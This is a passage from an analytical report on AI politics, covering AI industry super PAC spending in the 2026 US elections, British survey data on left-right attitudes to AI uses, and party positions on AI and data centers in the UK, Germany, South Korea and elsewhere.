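The result was striking because Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, which Trump had carried by 16 points, and in Texas, which he had carried by 14. AI groups spent only $81,000 in Kansas, and White's summary lists no AI money in the Texas race. Republicans could evidently lose seats that looked very safe without much AI industry spending in the race. It is also hard to tell from the nickname what Graham's critics were rejecting, since a voter might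 have disliked data centers without knowing who had paid for her advertisements.

### Whether voters punished AI money

Stan reports that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans whom Leading the Future supported in close races lost, but so did most of the Republicans whom Public First's side supported. The table shows selected races from White's summary, excluding crypto money.

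| Race | Main AI spending | Candidate it helped | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques, Republican | Lost |
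| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |

Republicans lost six of these seven races, regardless of which side of the AI industry was involved. In North Carolina, AI money was spent on both sides, including $612,000 against Buckhout from a group that wants stronger AI rules.

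White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the industry presents its results more favorably, usually by citing a high win rate, which a super PAC can get by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto network that was a model for the AI super PACs, claimed success in about 92% of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also supported candidates in safe seats, which could make its win rate look equally good. Sam Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

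A fair test would compare Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who didn't. White's *Election results* provides a starting point by separating competitive races, which forecasters rated "toss-up" or "lean", from those with a likely or certain winner. Researchers could then measure how much worse each candidate did than Trump had done in the same place in 2024. Suppose that in competitive races, Republicans with AI money did 11 points worse than Trump on average, and those without it did 10 points worse. AI money could then explain about one point of the 11-point drop.

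Even this comparison could mislead, because super PACs don't choose races at random. They may spend on candidates who are already in trouble, which would make their money seem to hurt the candidates it supports. Comparing Republicans funded by Leading the Future with Republicans funded by Public First would help, since voters who wanted to punish opposition to AI rules should have treated the two groups differently. Researchers could also test whether the source of the money matters by describing the same candidate to everyone in a survey and telling a random half that an AI company's executives had paid for the candidate's advertisements.

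Primaries are also useful evidence because all the candidates belong to the same party, but the two best-known results conflict. Anthropic's allies supported both Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won, and Bores, who lost.

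## Party alignment on AI outside the United States

Super PACs and open primaries are rare outside the United States, so AI companies have had fewer ways to influence elections elsewhere. Public opinion could still divide as it has in America, where most people want rules for AI whatever their party, but worry about AI has grown among Democrats and faded among Republicans. Britain is a good place to check this, because researchers there have compared the views of left and right on many uses of AI.

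### Left and right in Britain

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, measured people's politics with two scales from the British Social Attitudes survey, which asks respondents how far they agree with a series of statements. The left-right scale covers economic questions, such as whether the government should redistribute income. The libertarian-authoritarian scale covers questions of order and authority, such as whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. The two scales closely resemble the two axes of American politics.

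The researchers compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each. These groups are relative, so someone in the right-wing third might have fairly moderate views. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting concern from benefit gave each use a score between −3 and +3.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Right minus left | Authoritarian minus libertarian |
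|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who can get welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Facial recognition by police | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Assessing cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
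| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

People on the right were more positive about seven of the eight uses, but the difference was tiny for three of them. Left and right disagreed most about welfare and policing, which they argued about long before AI. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, American state legislators likewise disagreed along party lines about police AI but not about self-driving cars.

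The left saw roughly the same benefits as the right but had more concerns. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, while 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. 62% of the left worried about job losses from robotic care assistants, compared with 44% of the right, and 63% of the left worried about false accusations from police facial recognition, compared with 45% of the right.

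These differences mostly disappeared on questions about regulation. Laws that ban some uses of AI and guide the rest would make 76% of the left and 70% of the right more comfortable with it. Approval by a government regulator would reassure 58% of the left and 55% of the right. Income and digital skills were more closely related to these answers than politics was. But people might feel more comfortable with AI under such laws without demanding them, and the question did not mention any costs.

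Politics was also a weak predictor of opinions about most uses of AI. Even combined with age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills, it explained 16% of the variation in scores for police facial recognition and less than 10% for every other use.

The British right was already more positive about AI than the left by July 2025, when Sippy and colleagues published their results. American Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried that year. The left can therefore become the more worried side without a president like Trump telling the right that the danger is a hoax. The comparison is rough because Pew asked Americans about AI in daily life rather than about particular uses. The British results compare people by their values rather than by party, so they don't show whether supporters of the populist Reform UK differ from Conservatives.

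### Ideology and mood in other countries

Research in mainland Europe and Japan, reviewed by Sippy and colleagues, has likewise tended to find only weak links between people's politics and their views on regulating particular uses of AI. The left isn't always more suspicious of AI than the right. In *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024) surveyed 703 Israelis during the crisis over their right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. Left-wing respondents were more favorable toward using AI in government decisions, perhaps because they found it less threatening than the ministers it might replace.

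The largest of these studies, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China about international AI rules in the summer of 2024. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary agreements, which varied at random in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how they were enforced and what they covered. People preferred agreements with many members, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement. The researchers also compared left, center and right, but singled out the young and the highly educated as somewhat more supportive. "Left" and "right" mean something different in China, which has no competing parties, so an average across all six countries could hide left-right divisions in some of them.

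Attitudes to AI differ a great deal between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries, almost as many people were nervous about AI as were excited, and many were both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts the averages at 51% excited and 50% nervous. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, down eight points from 2025. Other anxious countries included the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

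People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more positive about AI than those in rich countries, even after accounting for age and education. Online polls probably exaggerate this difference, because the people they reach in countries such as India and Indonesia tend to be richer and more urban than the population as a whole.

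Public anxiety about AI doesn't determine government policy. Britons and Americans are both anxious about it, but by late 2026 the British prime minister was calling for international limits on AI while Trump still opposed strict regulation.

### Governments and oppositions

Conservative and Labour governments in the United Kingdom have followed similar AI policies. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), governments of both parties spent three years building up domestic AI and Britain's influence abroad. The parties' 2024 manifestos differed mainly in emphasis. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* describes the Conservatives as offering freer innovation, Labour and the Liberal Democrats as offering innovation with guardrails, and the Greens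 as concerned about working life.

Andy Burnham, who became Labour prime minister in the summer of 2026, did not at first treat AI as a priority, according to Manthorpe (*Andy Burnham's AI Question*). That changed on November 30, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute had warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). Burnham wants other countries to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. The Prime Minister's Office calls this hoped-for agreement the "Manchester Compact" (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

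Burnham also supports building data centers. In September, the Labour MP Ian Lavery asked him to back a moratorium, and he replied that he wouldn't go that far "at this point" (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). The same day, the think tank Verdant estimated that planned sites would create only about a quarter of the permanent jobs the industry projected, but the government and the trade body techUK rejected its method. In November, the chancellor, John Healey, said he would back data centers that benefited their communities (Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). Burnham is therefore close to Trump on data centers but closer to Bernie Sanders on rules for AI.

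Britain's Conservatives have sometimes wanted tougher rules on AI than Labour. In 2025, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats in the House of Lords backed amendments that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Labour's majority in the House of Commons removed the amendments. A right-wing party in opposition can side with musicians and authors against technology companies more easily than one seeking those companies' investment.

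Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, has been clearer about online speech than about AI. In July 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other websites. That suggests a preference for light regulation, but some of its new voters may not share it. *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, finds that voters leaving Labour who are anxious about AI tend to go to Reform if they no longer trust the state to act, and to the Greens if they still trust it. These voters might be leaving over immigration or the cost of living rather than AI. Reform could plausibly become either pro-AI or anti-AI.

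The German government that took office in 2025 combines the center-right Christian Democrats with the center-left Social Democrats, so neither party can easily attack the other over AI. Their coalition agreement promised large computing centers and a light-touch application of the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament had passed the act by 523 votes to 46. In November 2025, Germany and France asked for a one-year delay to its rules on high-risk systems. The Greens and the Left, both in opposition, have objected to government plans to let the police search the internet with facial recognition.

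The populist right Alternative for Germany (AfD) also opposes much European technology regulation, but for nationalist as well as economic reasons. It has used AI-generated pictures and videos heavily in its campaigns, and Elon Musk endorsed it before the 2025 election. It is the most pro-AI of these populist parties, although it may care more about opposing EU rules than about promoting the technology.

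In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed a basic law on AI with 260 of the 264 votes cast. Twelve days earlier it had impeached the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the next day it impeached his acting replacement. Parties that could barely cooperate on anything else agreed to promote the AI industry and regulate its riskier products. In the next presidential election, both main candidates promised AI investment of about 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion).

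South Korea's main parties disagreed about who should benefit from AI. Lee Jae-myung of the center-left Democratic Party, who won the 2025 presidential election, had suggested that the public could own 30% of a future Korean equivalent of Nvidia, and conservatives called the idea socialist. The parties also split over AI in schools. Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative government had introduced AI textbooks, and in August 2025 the Democratic majority stripped them of their official status over conservative objections. As in the American states, the parties agreed about AI in general but divided when it became part of an older dispute.

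South Korea has no close equivalent of Reform UK or the AfD. The nearest may be Lee Jun-seok's small Reform Party, which is popular with young men. Lee campaigned in 2025 on letting companies in new industries follow the lighter rules of other countries, a pro-technology position.

None of these countries has a prominent right-wing figure like Josh Hawley or Steve Bannon who criticizes AI companies. The American populist right may be unusual, or parties elsewhere may not have needed to take a position on these companies yet.

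### Small parties

In a multiparty system, a small party can take up an issue that larger ones avoid, and there is good evidence that this is happening with data centers. In August 2026, the Green Party of England and Wales called for a pause on most new data centers, exempting small local sites (O'Brien, *Green Party calls for data centre moratorium across the UK*). Most of the country was in drought, and the party's leader, Zack Polanski, accused Labour of putting "AI tech billionaires" ahead of communities short of water (Sheera, 2026, *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres*). The party hopes to make technology its next big issue (Radio Royal, *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings*).

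Greens elsewhere had acted even earlier. The BC Green Party's *Emily Lowan Calls for Moratorium on AI Data Centres* (2026) set out the demand in British Columbia, Canada, in May. Swarbrick (2026) made a similar call in New Zealand in July, in *Call for one-year pause on consenting new AI data centres*. Japan's Team Mirai, by contrast, is a small party founded on enthusiasm for technology. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno started it in 2025 to modernize politics with software, and it won a seat in parliament within months.

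It is less clear that small parties can influence large ones. A motion by Green and Labour MPs for a national moratorium attracted 20 signatures (UK Parliament, 2026) in a House of Commons with 650 members. The Greens could still hurt Labour by taking its voters. If Labour leads Reform by 34% to 33% in a district and loses two points to the Greens, Reform wins the seat. But *UK Compass* finds that the Greens do much worse in the closest districts than in safe ones, perhaps because left-wing voters there don't want to help Reform.

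The parties calling for a pause are all on the left, so they may strengthen left-right alignment even if AI divides the larger parties internally. Concern about superintelligence may not have that effect. More than 70 British parliamentarians had asked Burnham to support international safeguards by September, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). The marchers in London had mostly demanded action from companies and the government, not support for a party.

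### Welfare and the fear of job loss

Losing a job has worse consequences in some countries than in others. An American who loses a job may also lose health insurance, whereas a Briton keeps access to the National Health Service. Workers in countries with generous benefits might therefore be less afraid of AI and less likely to punish a government that welcomes it.

This is mostly conjecture. None of the surveys above compares similar workers under different welfare systems, and the international pattern doesn't fit it well, since people in emerging economies usually have weaker benefits than Europeans but feel better about AI. They may expect faster growth to create new jobs, in which case the benefits matter less. The UK ChatGPT experiment also suggested that personal fear isn't the only reason people want more help from the government.

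A generous welfare state could even make AI more contentious, because governments fund welfare largely by taxing work. According to IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026), Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, warned that if AI destroys jobs faster than it creates them, tax revenue will fall just as more people need help. He feared a populist backlash. Even voters who agreed about AI might then divide over whether to protect, for example, pensioners or the newly unemployed.

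### AI as a foreign power's product

Most countries buy their most advanced AI from American companies, so their politicians can treat it as a question of national independence. There is plenty of evidence that British politicians and policy experts do. Manthorpe reports that experts outside the United States panicked and urged their governments to act when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, had already promised to work with other "middle power nations" on AI, according to Holyrood's *AI is ‘defining currency’ of our age, says Liz Kendall* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommended a similar approach to the next prime minister.

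Dependence on American investment can also discourage governments from confronting AI companies. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argues that American-style resistance to AI would not work in Britain because the country relies so much on that investment. A British moratorium might send data centers to France without slowing AI.

Evidence about voters is thinner. Gallego and colleagues found that people in all six countries preferred the United Nations to lead an AI agreement, so they seem to care who leads one. But Americans shared this preference, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone would vote for a party that promised to reduce dependence on American AI.

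National independence in AI could appeal to both left and right, since the left distrusts large corporations and the right distrusts foreign control. But it is awkward for populist parties that admire Trump. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that populists and technology companies both dislike regulators and courts that get in their way. The AfD can attack the AI Act as interference from Brussels, but it would find it harder to attack dependence on American AI after accepting Musk's support.
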